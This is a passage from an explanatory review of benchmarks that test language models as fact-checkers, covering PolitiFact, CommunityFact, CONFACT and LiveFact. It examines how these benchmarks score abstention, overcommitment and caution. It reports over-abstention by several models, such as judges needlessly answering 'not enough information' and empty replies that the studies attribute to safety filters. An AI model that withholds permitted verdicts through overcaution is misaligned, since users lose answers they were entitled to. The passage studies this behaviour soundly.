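When they answered from memory, the models did badly. Always answering "false" would be right on 31% of these claims, while GPT-4o was right on 27% and DeepSeek-V3 on 26%. Their macro-F1 was still well above the 0.08 that the constant answer would get. The scoring partly explains the low accuracy, since it gives no credit for "not enough information" and counts "mostly false" as wrong when PolitiFact chose "false". DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3, a much older model, reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims when it only had to separate true from false.

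Reasoning made little difference. o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o, the standard model DeVerna and colleagues compare it with, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash. We would expect this if the models mostly lacked facts, because thinking for longer doesn't supply them.

Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Google's. GPT-4o Search scored 0.50 higher than GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly lower with search than without it, and only 14 of its 6,137 answers contained a link, so it may seldom have searched or used what it found. GPT-4o Search gave at least one link in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim, so it had found the published answer. A new claim has no such article yet, and DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news.

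The two OpenAI search models mostly cited fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets and government pages. The sources tended to have high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether this pattern comes from the models, the search engine behind them, or a link between reliability and political leaning among news sites.

### Summaries that contain the verdict

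The scores near 0.90 in the last column are weak evidence that automated fact-checking is solved, because the prompt usually contained the correct verdict. Every summary ended with the words "PolitiFact verdict" and the grade, and for 98% of claims the six summaries in the prompt included the one about the claim itself. A program that found the matching summary and copied its grade would therefore be right about 98% of the time.

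Most of the models scored below that, at around 85% accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 41%, even though its prompt almost always contained the correct grade. The test therefore measures whether a model can find the relevant text in its prompt and copy the grade from it, which small models also fail to do.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the key limitation of these models is access to the right information, not how they reason over it. Their experiment supports the claim about access but can't support the one about reasoning, because a model with the verdict in its prompt doesn't need to weigh the evidence. Deleting the grade from each summary would not fix this, since GPT-3.5 had instructions to focus each summary on the article's main conclusion. A fair test would supply the facts PolitiFact gathered without its conclusions.

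The curated database is still useful. False claims come back in new wording for years, and a system that recognises one and retrieves an existing fact-check saves a journalist from repeating the work. But the gain from curated context isn't evidence of better judgement, and the headline average improvement of 233% is large mainly because the starting scores were so low.

The best system, GPT-4o Search with six summaries, got about 500 claims wrong. About 300 of these were "pants on fire" claims that it graded as something else, mostly "false". PolitiFact uses both grades for inaccurate statements but reserves "pants on fire" for ridiculous ones. Most of the system's errors were therefore about how absurd a false claim was, and few readers would mind them.

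For most other models, much of the shortfall comes from abstention. With six summaries, DeepSeek-V3 had an average precision of 0.97 and an average recall of 0.84. The grades it chose were nearly always right, but it gave no grade for roughly one claim in eight.

In an appendix, DeVerna and colleagues check whether the models answered "not enough information" at the right times. They count that answer as correct when the matching summary was missing from the prompt and wrong when it was there. By this standard, the models had low precision and low recall. Retrieval succeeded for 97% of claims across the tests, but the models graded only about 90%, so at least seven in ten of their abstentions must have come when PolitiFact's verdict was in the prompt.

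The models also often gave a grade when the matching summary was absent. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because another summary in the prompt could cover the same falsehood, or the model could have learned the answer in training. One sign that the models responded to missing evidence is that they abstained almost twice as often on "pants on fire" claims, for which retrieval failed more often than for other grades.

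### Web search on claims from social media

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and harder test of web search. It uses Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts on the social network X. X shows a note publicly only after raters with differing viewpoints have found it helpful. GPT-5.5 turned posts and notes from 2025 into 15,992 self-contained claims about politics and finance, in five languages. A claim counts as false if the note refutes it and true if the note supports it.

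They tested ten models on the 3,578 most recent claims. The models saw the claim and its date and had to answer true or false, with no option to abstain. Three of the models could also think at length or search the web. Their macro-F1 scores were:

| Model | Direct answer | With thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
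| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| Always "true" | 38.6 | 38.6 | 38.6 |

Without thinking or search, GPT-5-nano did no better than a program that calls every claim true. Thinking substantially improved GPT-5-nano and Grok, but it made Gemini slightly worse and lowered the scores of two open Qwen3 models by about 4 points each. Search improved all three models that could use it, by 11 to 21 points over thinking alone. Gemini was one of the three, although search had not helped an older Gemini model on PolitiFact claims.

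Grok's score of 83.8 is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. When Singh and colleagues independently checked a sample of claims, they agreed with the note-based label in 90.3% of cases, so even a perfect fact-checker would be marked wrong on almost one claim in ten. Some disagreements arose because GPT-5.5 had worded the claim more sharply than the post had, and others involved contested matters such as the status of Kashmir.

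The models with web search tended to choose different sources from the ones that note writers cited and raters found helpful. When Singh and colleagues gave them the note writers' links as a starting point, their verdicts improved. This supports curated evidence better than the PolitiFact experiment does, because the models received links to relevant pages rather than labels they could copy. Published verdicts could still have helped, since some links may lead to fact-checks of the same post, which an open search can also find.

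### When sources disagree

In the tests so far, the difficulty was mostly finding the right page. A search can also return pages that contradict each other. In 2020, Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake and planned to sue. A model given both reports has to choose which outlet to rely on.

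Ge, Wu and colleagues built CONFACT, a dataset of claims with conflicting evidence, for *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and saved the top ten Google results. GPT-4 judged whether each page supported or refuted the claim. It found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them.

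The researchers gave three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen-2 and Mistral, the five most relevant paragraphs for each claim and tried several ways of getting an answer. They also tried adding a description of each source's reliability, based on ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. These are some of the results on the 611 claims:

| Method | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Llama 3.1, macro-F1 | Mistral, accuracy | Mistral, macro-F1 |
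|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 79.5 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 44.3 |
| Direct answer | 71.4 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| One answer per paragraph, then majority vote | 79.9 | 46.0 | 79.5 | 45.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.6 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 71.5 |
| Direct answer, with source descriptions | 73.2 | 68.0 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with source descriptions | 78.1 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| Direct answer, favouring paragraphs from credible sources | 67.8 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 67.8 |

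Four in five of these claims are false, so hardly any method is more accurate than always answering "no". Among the methods without source descriptions, majority voting is the most accurate, but its macro-F1 shows that it is almost the same as answering "no" to everything. Ge and colleagues warn that voting amplifies misinformation when misleading pages outnumber reliable ones. That may happen with some claims, but the scores suggest the simpler problem that voting almost never produced a "yes".

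Descriptions of the sources helped, though less than Ge and colleagues say. They report that Llama 3.1's macro-F1 on these claims improved by 10 points. In their results table, the largest gain from adding descriptions without changing the method is about 3 points, and that gain required a language model to write descriptions of outlets the website had not rated. When Llama reasoned step by step, the descriptions made almost no difference.

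Using credibility earlier, to decide which paragraphs the model sees, lowered the scores. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible source may not address the claim. Increasing the number of paragraphs from five to ten didn't help either, and they report that GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the open models.

People find this hard as well. Four researchers who work on language processing each judged ten of the claims from the same kind of material. They were right about half the time, whether or not they saw source descriptions, and often answered "unsure". They rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources they saw that Media Bias/Fact Check considers unreliable. "Unsure" is arguably a sensible response to two pages that contradict each other, but CONFACT has no label for it. A model that recognises the conflict but can't resolve it still has to answer yes or no, so the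 test doesn't measure whether models know when to withhold a verdict.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Two of these studies tested the same version of GPT-4o mini, so the difference in its scores comes from the tests. Its macro-F1 on LiveFact was 69.5 three days after the headline. On PolitiFact claims, it was 23 from memory and 89 with summaries.

| Test | Possible answers | Evidence | Origin of the claims | Accuracy of the best constant answer |
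|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveFact, three days after the headline | Real, fake, ambiguous | Headlines | o4-mini, from news of November 2025 | 34% |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Six grades or "not enough information" | None, web search, or summaries with verdicts | Statements that PolitiFact checked, 2007 to 2024 | 31% |
| Singh and colleagues | True, false | None or web search | GPT-5.5, from posts and notes of 2025 | 63% |
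| Ge and colleagues | Yes, no | Paragraphs from web pages that disagree | Fact-checked claims with conflicting search results | 80% |

The number of labels changes what a score means. GPT-5.2 on LiveFact and GPT-4o Search on PolitiFact's six grades both reached 77% accuracy, far above what they would have scored by giving the same answer every time. On CONFACT, 77% is worse than always answering "no". Subtracting the score for a constant answer would correct for some of this, but not for differences in the evidence supplied, since a headline leaves out most of what a reporter knows and a PolitiFact summary includes the conclusion.

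Where the claims come from matters just as much. o4-mini generated LiveFact's false claims, often in wording that gave them away. PolitiFact's journalists chose statements that seemed worth checking, and these often mix truth and falsehood. Ge and colleagues kept only claims on which the search results disagreed, which removed the easy ones.

Models can also recall more about some claims than others. When Deng and colleagues repeated their deletion test over several rounds, the models kept giving some firm verdicts, and the researchers concluded that such models rely more on memory than on the evidence provided. Some of these verdicts may still have been based on evidence in the text, because annotators of datasets such as FEVER marked enough sentences to justify each label but not every sentence that could support the claim.

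Memory probably matters less on LiveFact, because its stories date from November 2025, after even GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff of August 2025. PolitiFact's claims are older, so a model may have read both a claim and its grade during training, though the low scores without evidence suggest that models memorized few of the grades.

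## Do models say so when the evidence is missing?

Three days before a story's headline, LiveFact's evidence settles only 694 of the 4,392 claims. The right answer to the other 3,698 under the Inference key is "ambiguous", so a model's score depends mostly on how readily it abstains. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B score within 3 points of each other three days after the headline, but 59 points apart three days before it. The table gives the early scores that Xu and colleagues report for ten of their models.

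| Model | Inference accuracy | Inference macro-F1 | Classification accuracy | Reasoning gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 | +37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 47.6 | +33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7 | 60.3 | 40.7 | +38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 43.7 | +34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 55.0 | 48.8 | +25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.9 | 55.9 | 51.9 | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 51.9 | +16.6 |
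| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 54.5 | 52.3 | +14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 38.1 | 45.6 | −7.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 33.5 | 44.9 | −21.2 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2 | 30.5 | 33.5 | +50.7 |

Llama 3.3 70B gave 1,041 right answers. Even if all of them were abstentions, it abstained on only 28% of the claims that called for it. Xu and colleagues found that its replies were properly formatted, so it must have overcommitted on most of the rest. Qwen3-235B is the most accurate model once the news is out, but before then it is 16 points behind the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

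The results were similar on the December 2025 edition. Llama 3.3 70B scored 22.6%, with a macro-F1 of 32.0, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 82.8%, with a macro-F1 of 57.8. Llama's tendency to overcommit on these claims is therefore not limited to one month's news.

No model in the table is as accurate as the program that always answers "ambiguous". Macro-F1 ranks that program near the bottom, but it also gives good models fairly low scores, because the unsettled claims outnumber the settled ones by more than five to one. A model that is right on 85% of both kinds would still call about 555 unsettled claims "real" or "fake", nearly as many as the 590 settled claims it labels correctly, so its precision on those two labels would be only about 0.5. If it split those 555 errors evenly between the two labels and answered "ambiguous" on the settled claims it missed, its macro-F1 would be about 73, so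 GPT-5.2's 64 is a better result than it seems.

### What the reasoning gap counts

Xu and colleagues sort the models by their reasoning gap, the difference between the two accuracies in the table. They call models with a large positive gap, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, "uncertainty aware", and describe Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-4B as overconfident.

A little algebra shows what the gap rewards. Assume, as the scores suggest, that LiveFact collected one set of verdicts and marked it against both keys. The keys agree on 2,167 claims, and these cancel out in the subtraction. On the other 2,225, the Inference key has "ambiguous" and the Classification key has the label that later news would justify. Let $A$ be the number of these claims on which the model abstained, and $G$ the number on which it guessed the later label. Then

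$$\text{reasoning gap} = \frac{A - G}{4{,}392}$$

The largest possible gap is 50.7 points (2,225 divided by 4,392), which the constant answer achieves. The formula leaves out the 694 claims that the headlines had already settled, so a model can abstain on all of them without reducing the gap. The gap therefore rewards frequent abstention and doesn't measure whether a model abstains on the right claims.

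It also gives wrong guesses a better score than right ones. Suppose two models overcommit on the same thousand claims, and the first usually guesses the label that later news confirms while the second usually guesses the opposite. The first model has a larger $G$ and so a smaller gap, although both ignored the lack of evidence equally often.

Xu and colleagues warn that always guessing "ambiguous" would score well on accuracy without any reasoning, and they report macro-F1 for that reason. But they calculate the gap from accuracy. Calculating it from macro-F1 would cut the gap for always guessing "ambiguous" to about 14 points, below those of the best models. Llama 3.1 8B would still come first, with a gap of about 24 points.

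### Abstention that ends when the evidence arrives

Llama 3.1 8B shows why a score from one date is not enough. It has the largest gap of any model and one of the best macro-F1 scores before the event. Once the headlines arrive, its accuracy settles at 50%, compared with 72% for Qwen3-32B and 34% for a program that ignores its input. A newsroom that chose it for its caution would get wrong verdicts on half the claims that the news had already settled.

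A sound test of epistemic humility must measure both how often the model abstains when the evidence is missing and how often it abstains when the evidence is there. The first rate should be high and the second low.

Xu and colleagues' main results table doesn't list these rates, but the accuracies in it put limits on them. GPT-5.2 was right on 3,545 claims three days before the headline. At most 694 of those can be settled claims, so at least 2,851 were correct abstentions, which is 77% of the unsettled claims. Three days after the headline it was right on 3,395. At most 1,489 of those can be ambiguous claims, so it gave at least 1,906 correct firm verdicts, or 66% of the 2,903 settled claims. It can't have abstained on more than the remaining 34%, and the true rate may be much lower. By Xu and colleagues' count, GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous" on the headline day to only 10.6% of the fake claims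 that the evidence had settled. Calculated in the same way, the limits for each model are:

| Model | Abstained on unsettled claims, three days before | Abstained on settled claims, three days after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | at least 77% | at most 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | at least 80% | at most 43% |
| GPT-4o | at least 70% | at most 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | at least 69% | at most 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | at least 63% | at most 29% |
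| Qwen3-235B | at least 60% | at most 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | at least 74% | at most 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | at least 75% | at most 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% to 28% | at most 46% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 passes most clearly, and Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also pass. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B also abstained much less once the evidence was available, but they had abstained less often than those four models before then. Both failed to abstain on roughly a fifth or more of the unsettled claims, and possibly on more than a third, so they check claims better after the event than before it. Llama 3.3 70B fails because it rarely abstained even when the evidence was missing.

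Within these limits, Llama 3.1 8B may have abstained just as often after the event as before. It probably abstained somewhat less, because a model that always answered "ambiguous" would not have a macro-F1 of 60 before the event. The accuracies alone don't show how many of its later errors were needless abstentions and how many were other mistakes, and they don't support calling it more aware of uncertainty than GPT-5.2. In December, Llama again scored 79% before the headline and 50% after.

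DeepSeek-V3.1 is borderline in November, partly because a fair number of its answers seem to be missing. In December it passes comfortably, abstaining at least 79% of the time before and at most 38% after.

Tracking individual claims from one date to the next would provide the most convincing evidence. At least 2,209 claims moved from unsettled to settled in the six days between the first and last evidence sets. GPT-5.2 made 847 errors on the first set and 997 on the last. Even if each error fell on a different one of those 2,209 claims, GPT-5.2 would still have abstained at first and then given the right verdict on 365 of them. Qwen3-32B did so on at least 218. The true numbers are probably much higher, and researchers with the raw outputs could count them quickly.

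### Missing evidence and insufficient evidence

Insufficient evidence is much easier to notice when the headlines are about a different subject than when they cover the right subject but don't quite establish the claim. In the second case, the overlap in names and places looks like support.

Both kinds occur in LiveFact's earliest evidence. In *livefact 2026 01*, a story filed under 4 January about damage to a telecom cable in the Baltic Sea includes the "real" claim that Finnish police seized a ship sailing from Russia and arrested two people. Reuters had reported the seizure by 31 December, so the evidence up to 1 January would confirm half of the claim. If no headline had yet mentioned the arrests, the right answer would still be "ambiguous", but that would be harder to recognize than it is for a claim about a speech that nobody has yet given or announced.

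Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested whether skill at recognizing absent evidence carries over to the harder task of recognizing insufficient evidence. They trained the same small classifier several times on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, and changed only the evidence attached to the "not enough information" examples. That evidence was a fixed marker for no evidence in one version, an unrelated passage in another, and in others a passage that shared many words with the claim but did not settle it.

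They then tested each classifier on 54 held-out examples of the hard kind, in which two annotators had confirmed that the evidence was insufficient. The classifier trained on the marker recognised none of them, although it had been perfect on examples with the marker. The classifier trained on unrelated passages recognised 22%, and the one trained on related but insufficient passages recognised 69%. Most of the errors were cases where a classifier wrongly labelled the claim as supported. The classifiers were also confident in these errors. The one trained on the marker assigned an average probability of 1.3% to "not enough information".

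These were small classifiers, and large language models don't necessarily share the weakness. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, handled the hard examples well with no special training. Its performance collapsed in the same way only after Qiu and colleagues trained it further on the examples with the marker. On LiveFact, an accuracy of 80% before the event combines results from easy cases, where evidence is absent, and hard ones, where it is insufficient. Without a count of each, nobody can say how well GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-32B would do on the hard cases alone.

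Examples with insufficient evidence are difficult to label. Qiu and colleagues had annotators check 250 candidate examples that were supposed to be insufficient, and 10.8% were invalid, for instance because the passage did settle the claim. A model that correctly gives a firm verdict on such a claim looks overcommitted because the label is wrong. LiveFact's reviewers had to judge sufficiency for thousands of claims on three dates, so labelling errors may also explain some of the apparent overcommitment there.

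### How much depends on the instructions

Llama 3.3 70B's 23.7% was measured with LiveFact's standard prompt, and other instructions might have produced a different number. Wording seems to matter most for distinguishing evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that does not mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) has a language model write encyclopedia articles from its own knowledge and then checks them. It gives its fact-checking model a strict rule with three worked examples: if the evidence does not mention something, the verdict is "insufficient", never "refuted". According to the paper, a naive judge without that rule confuses the two and overcounts false claims.

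That rule would fit poorly with LiveFact, where a "fake" claim may contain invented details that no headline contradicts. A model that followed it would abstain more before the event and lose points on fake claims afterwards. A developer who would rather have the model abstain less and catch more fake claims can tell it to treat a conspicuous lack of coverage as evidence, much as AVeriTeC's guidelines do.

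The program around a language model can also cause overcommitment. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared three large language models with an entailment model, a smaller program that estimates whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. On CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research, the entailment model gave firm verdicts on 978 of the 1,025 claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence". The language models were 79% to 84% accurate on all of CliniFact, where always answering "not enough evidence" would score 65%.

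The entailment model had often correctly classified the evidence as neutral. For one claim, "neither" accounted for 97% of the weighted probability. But the rule that turned probabilities into a verdict compared only support with contradiction, so the answer was "support" because support had slightly more of the remaining 3%. Changing the rule might have fixed this, but replacing the model would not have.

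Systems that have to search for evidence as well as read it seem to do very badly on the "not enough evidence" label. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that in the second public competition on AVeriTeC claims, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". A system that searches the web will nearly always find something, and systems gain little from getting these labels right because few AVeriTeC claims have them.

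### Question answering shows the same failure

Question-answering researchers have studied the problem for longer, usually with systems that retrieve passages and then write an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if it contains the information needed for a definitive, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

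A passage that clearly states a falsehood is still sufficient by this definition. This makes it possible to judge sufficiency without knowing the truth, which news checkers often don't know when a story breaks. But checking for sufficiency does not protect against a source that is confidently wrong.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort questions from three datasets by whether the retrieved context was sufficient. It had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. Among the 2024 models they tested, the larger ones (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) mostly answered correctly when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, though Claude abstained more than the other two. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even when the context was sufficient.

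Giving the models retrieved passages made them abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is appropriate, since the passages answer many of the questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any context raises a model's confidence, even when it doesn't help answer the question.

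A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than its averages suggest. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned the future, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. Letting the models search raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

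Three of those models are also in the LiveFact tables above. With search, GPT-4o mini abstained correctly on 47.6% of the unanswerable questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 48.5% and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-235B on 52.5%. On LiveFact before the event, however, Llama's accuracy is 43 points below Qwen3-235B's and 50 points below GPT-4o mini's. So Llama's overcommitment on news claims is not a general inability to admit ignorance. It may come from the prompt, the form of the task, or how Llama treats claims that sound like ordinary news. A ranking from one kind of abstention test is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on another.

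Xie and colleagues report that models also abstain more often when search results contain direct evidence that the question has no answer. A model checking a claim that someone has died is therefore probably more likely to abstain if the search returns a report that police have not confirmed the death than if it returns only headlines that don't mention it.

### When a verdict without evidence is right

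The models Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions whose context was insufficient. Many of these answers came from what the models remembered from training. Others combined a remembered fact with a partial clue in the passages, and some questions had so few possible answers that a guess could succeed. In a few cases, the model that judged whether the context was sufficient was wrong. Joren and colleagues conclude that a system should not abstain every time the context is insufficient, because it would lose many correct answers.

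The same applies to claims. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the relevant evidence from two models, one still gave firm verdicts on 43 of 300 claims, 27 of which matched the label. The other gave firm verdicts on 21, of which 17 matched. But a correct verdict is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer to an open question, because a model that picks between "real" and "fake" at random will be right half the time, while one that guesses an actress's name will rarely be right.

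This could explain how Llama 3.3 70B overcommitted so often and still matched many of the final labels. Its gap of −21.2 points means it guessed the later label on at least 931 of the 2,225 claims in dispute. Tossing a coin would have matched about 1,110, so we can't tell from the accuracies alone whether the model did better than chance. A reader who received one of its verdicts three days early couldn't have told either.

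A model can sometimes judge a claim without any report of the event. One fake claim in *livefact 2026 01*, about a story from January 2026, is that Keir Starmer announced a bill to return Britain to the EU single market by 2025. A bill announced in 2026 can't take effect the year before, so a model that called the claim fake from the dates alone would be reasoning well. But its answer would count as wrong under the Inference key if the reviewers judged that the early headlines didn't settle the claim.

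Whether a verdict without evidence is an error therefore depends on what the user asked. If they asked what these headlines establish, the verdict is a wrong answer even if the claim later proves true. A user who asks whether the claim is true may be well served by a model that uses what it knows, provided that it gives a reason they can check, such as an impossible date. For most breaking news, a model can only judge whether a story sounds plausible, and fabricated stories are usually written to sound plausible.

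## Can a model be too cautious?

GPT-5.2 abstained on most LiveFact claims before the news broke and gave firm verdicts on most of them afterwards, but it still abstained on some. Xu and colleagues regard such caution as the typical failure of the best models. They base this on a count of GPT-5.2's responses to the 1,390 claims that were fake under the Inference key on the day of the headline.

| GPT-5.2's verdict | Claims | Share |
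|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,157 | 83.2% |
| Ambiguous | 147 | 10.6% |
| No output | 83 | 6.0% |
| Real | 3 | 0.2% |

They add the ambiguous verdicts to the missing ones and call the combined 16.5% "over-safety". Because the model judged only three fake claims to be real, they conclude that its difficulty now lies in setting the right level of caution rather than in telling truth from falsehood.

The count can't support such a broad conclusion, because it leaves out the ambiguous claims, where any overcommitment would show. GPT-5.2 was right on about 3,349 of the 4,392 claims that day. Of those correct verdicts, 1,157 were on fake claims, which leaves about 2,192 on the other 3,002 claims, or 73%. So about 810 of its 1,043 errors were on real and ambiguous claims. Some of these were probably empty replies, but the rest could be needless abstentions, overcommitment or plain mistakes.

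### Did the headlines settle the claim?

Xu and colleagues illustrate the 147 ambiguous verdicts with the claim that a US diplomat privately demanded the release of 200 Palestinian prisoners. They say official minutes contradict this claim, but the evidence was only headlines. They also argue that the absence of the invented details from the coverage should have been enough for GPT-5.2 to answer "fake", and that the model required "an impossible level of direct negation".

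But a demand made in private talks may well go unreported, so "ambiguous" seems right under AVeriTeC's rules as well as FEVER's. The best argument for "fake" is that the claim is probably invented, since precise figures from secret meetings are common in made-up stories and o4-mini wrote LiveFact's fake claims by adding such details to real events. A model that answers "fake" for this reason will usually be right, but it will be judging how the claim sounds, and the Inference key is supposed to reward judging the evidence.

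GPT-5.2 probably often called a claim fake without direct evidence against it. Seven of the first ten fake claims in the November file mention leaks, secrets or confidential material, which headlines can rarely contradict directly. If the whole file is like this, at least half of all the fake claims mention such material and were called fake by GPT-5.2. Ten claims are a small sample, but they suggest that a strict reader might find GPT-5.2 too bold on these claims rather than too cautious.

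### Empty replies on sensitive news

The 83 missing verdicts are a different problem, which Xu and colleagues attribute to safety filters that react to the names of conflict zones and political leaders. In their example, GPT-5.2 returned an empty string when given a fabricated claim about military action in a conflict zone.

The safety filter is a guess, because an empty string doesn't show why the model gave no verdict. A limit on the length of the reply or a failed request could produce the same result. GPT-5.2's accuracy and macro-F1 on the day of the headline imply that it left about 5% of all claims unanswered, close to the 6% for fake ones. If a filter is responsible, it seems to react to the subject of the news rather than to whether the claim is false, so it would also block verdicts on true claims about wars and leaders.

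Xu and colleagues could test this directly, because they made a copy of the benchmark with invented names. If GPT-5.2 answered the renamed versions of claims it had left blank, the original names were probably the trigger. But they report results on the renamed claims for only three open models.

Refusals also need a different remedy from abstentions. A program can detect an empty reply and send the claim to a person or another model, but it can't tell a needless "ambiguous" from a justified one. Counting refusals as abstentions overstates GPT-5.2's tendency to abstain.

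### A larger model that decided less often

Over-abstention is easier to show when the model has the evidence that human annotators used to reach their verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues gave models this evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, of which 105 were supported, 105 refuted, 45 "not enough information" and 45 "conflicting evidence". For each claim, the models received a set of passages, usually eight, that mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims, and they could not search for more.

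They first tested four open models as single judges. Each judge read the claim and the packet once and returned one of the four labels. In the table, a needless abstention means that the judge answered "not enough information" when the claim had a different label. A decided verdict is any of the other three answers.

| Judge | Correct, of 300 | "Not enough information" | Needless abstentions | Decided verdicts | Decided verdicts that were correct |
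|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 93 | 60 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 151 | 113 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 139 | 103 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 218 | 176 | 79 | 72% |

The smallest model did best. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was right slightly more often when it gave a verdict, but it gave one much less often, and it scored 10 points lower than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model (95% interval: about 5 to 15 points).

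Compared with the 9B judge, the 27B judge gave 35 fewer correct verdicts and 22 fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade only for a user who minds a wrong verdict at least 1.6 times as much as they value a correct one. Nemotron's caution is harder to justify, because it gave 61 fewer correct verdicts than the 27B judge and only 6 fewer wrong ones.

The ranking also depends on how many claims are unsettled. The 27B judge recognised 38 of the 45 "not enough information" claims, and the 9B judge recognised 33. If each judge kept its success rates on settled and unsettled claims in a set like LiveFact's earliest one, where about five in six claims are unsettled, the 27B judge would lead by about 7 points.

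Almost all of the difference between the two Qwen judges is on true claims. They recognised nearly the same number of refuted claims (73 and 74 of 105), but the 27B judge recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, against 72 for the 9B judge. The prompt helps explain this. It allows "supported" only when the evidence establishes the whole claim, so a single missing detail rules out that verdict, but it allows "refuted" when the evidence contradicts any part of the claim.

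One claim is that two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage in the packet reports that "the pair" threw bacon at a man and each received eight months, but it doesn't name them. The 9B judge called the missing names "a minor gap" and answered "supported", as the annotators had. The 27B and Gemma judges answered "not enough information" because nothing connected the named men to the event.

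The larger models followed the prompt more literally here and lost a point because the annotators had applied a looser standard. As with the 200 prisoners, they look too cautious only under one view of what counts as enough evidence. Most readers would accept the bacon passage as support, since another pair of people is unlikely to have received the same sentence for the same odd crime.

Pavlíček and colleagues warn that the result may partly reflect their setup. They developed the prompt with the 9B model and didn't test one tuned for the 27B model. They also compressed all the models to run on one machine and switched off their reasoning. Joren and colleagues found the opposite pattern in question answering, where the larger models tended to answer when they should have abstained. Pavlíček's experiment therefore shows that a developer can't assume a larger model will be a better judge,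 but not that larger models are more cautious in general.

### Voting and auditing

Pavlíček and colleagues then tried two ways of using more computation on each claim. In the simpler one, the 9B judge read the packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the most common verdict was used. This raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196. The five readings agreed on only 200 of the 300 claims, so the order of the passages alone affected many verdicts.

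The other was a procedure with several roles, which they call a Tribunal:

1. An advocate and a challenger each propose quotations from the packet and say whether each one supports or refutes the claim.
2. A program checks that the quotations really appear in the packet.
3. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing what its proposer said about it, and decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
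4. The program accepts a quotation if the auditor and the proposer agree and a set of fixed rules allows the inference. It derives the verdict from the accepted quotations, and abstains if there are none.

On its own, this procedure did worse than the single judge. With the 9B model in every role, it was right on 164 claims, and five other assignments of models to roles got between 153 and 164 right. The 9B version abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the 9B judge had got right. When it did reach a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, only slightly more often than the judge, at 75%. It also couldn't recognise conflicting evidence in practice, which reduced its number of correct verdicts by up to 45.

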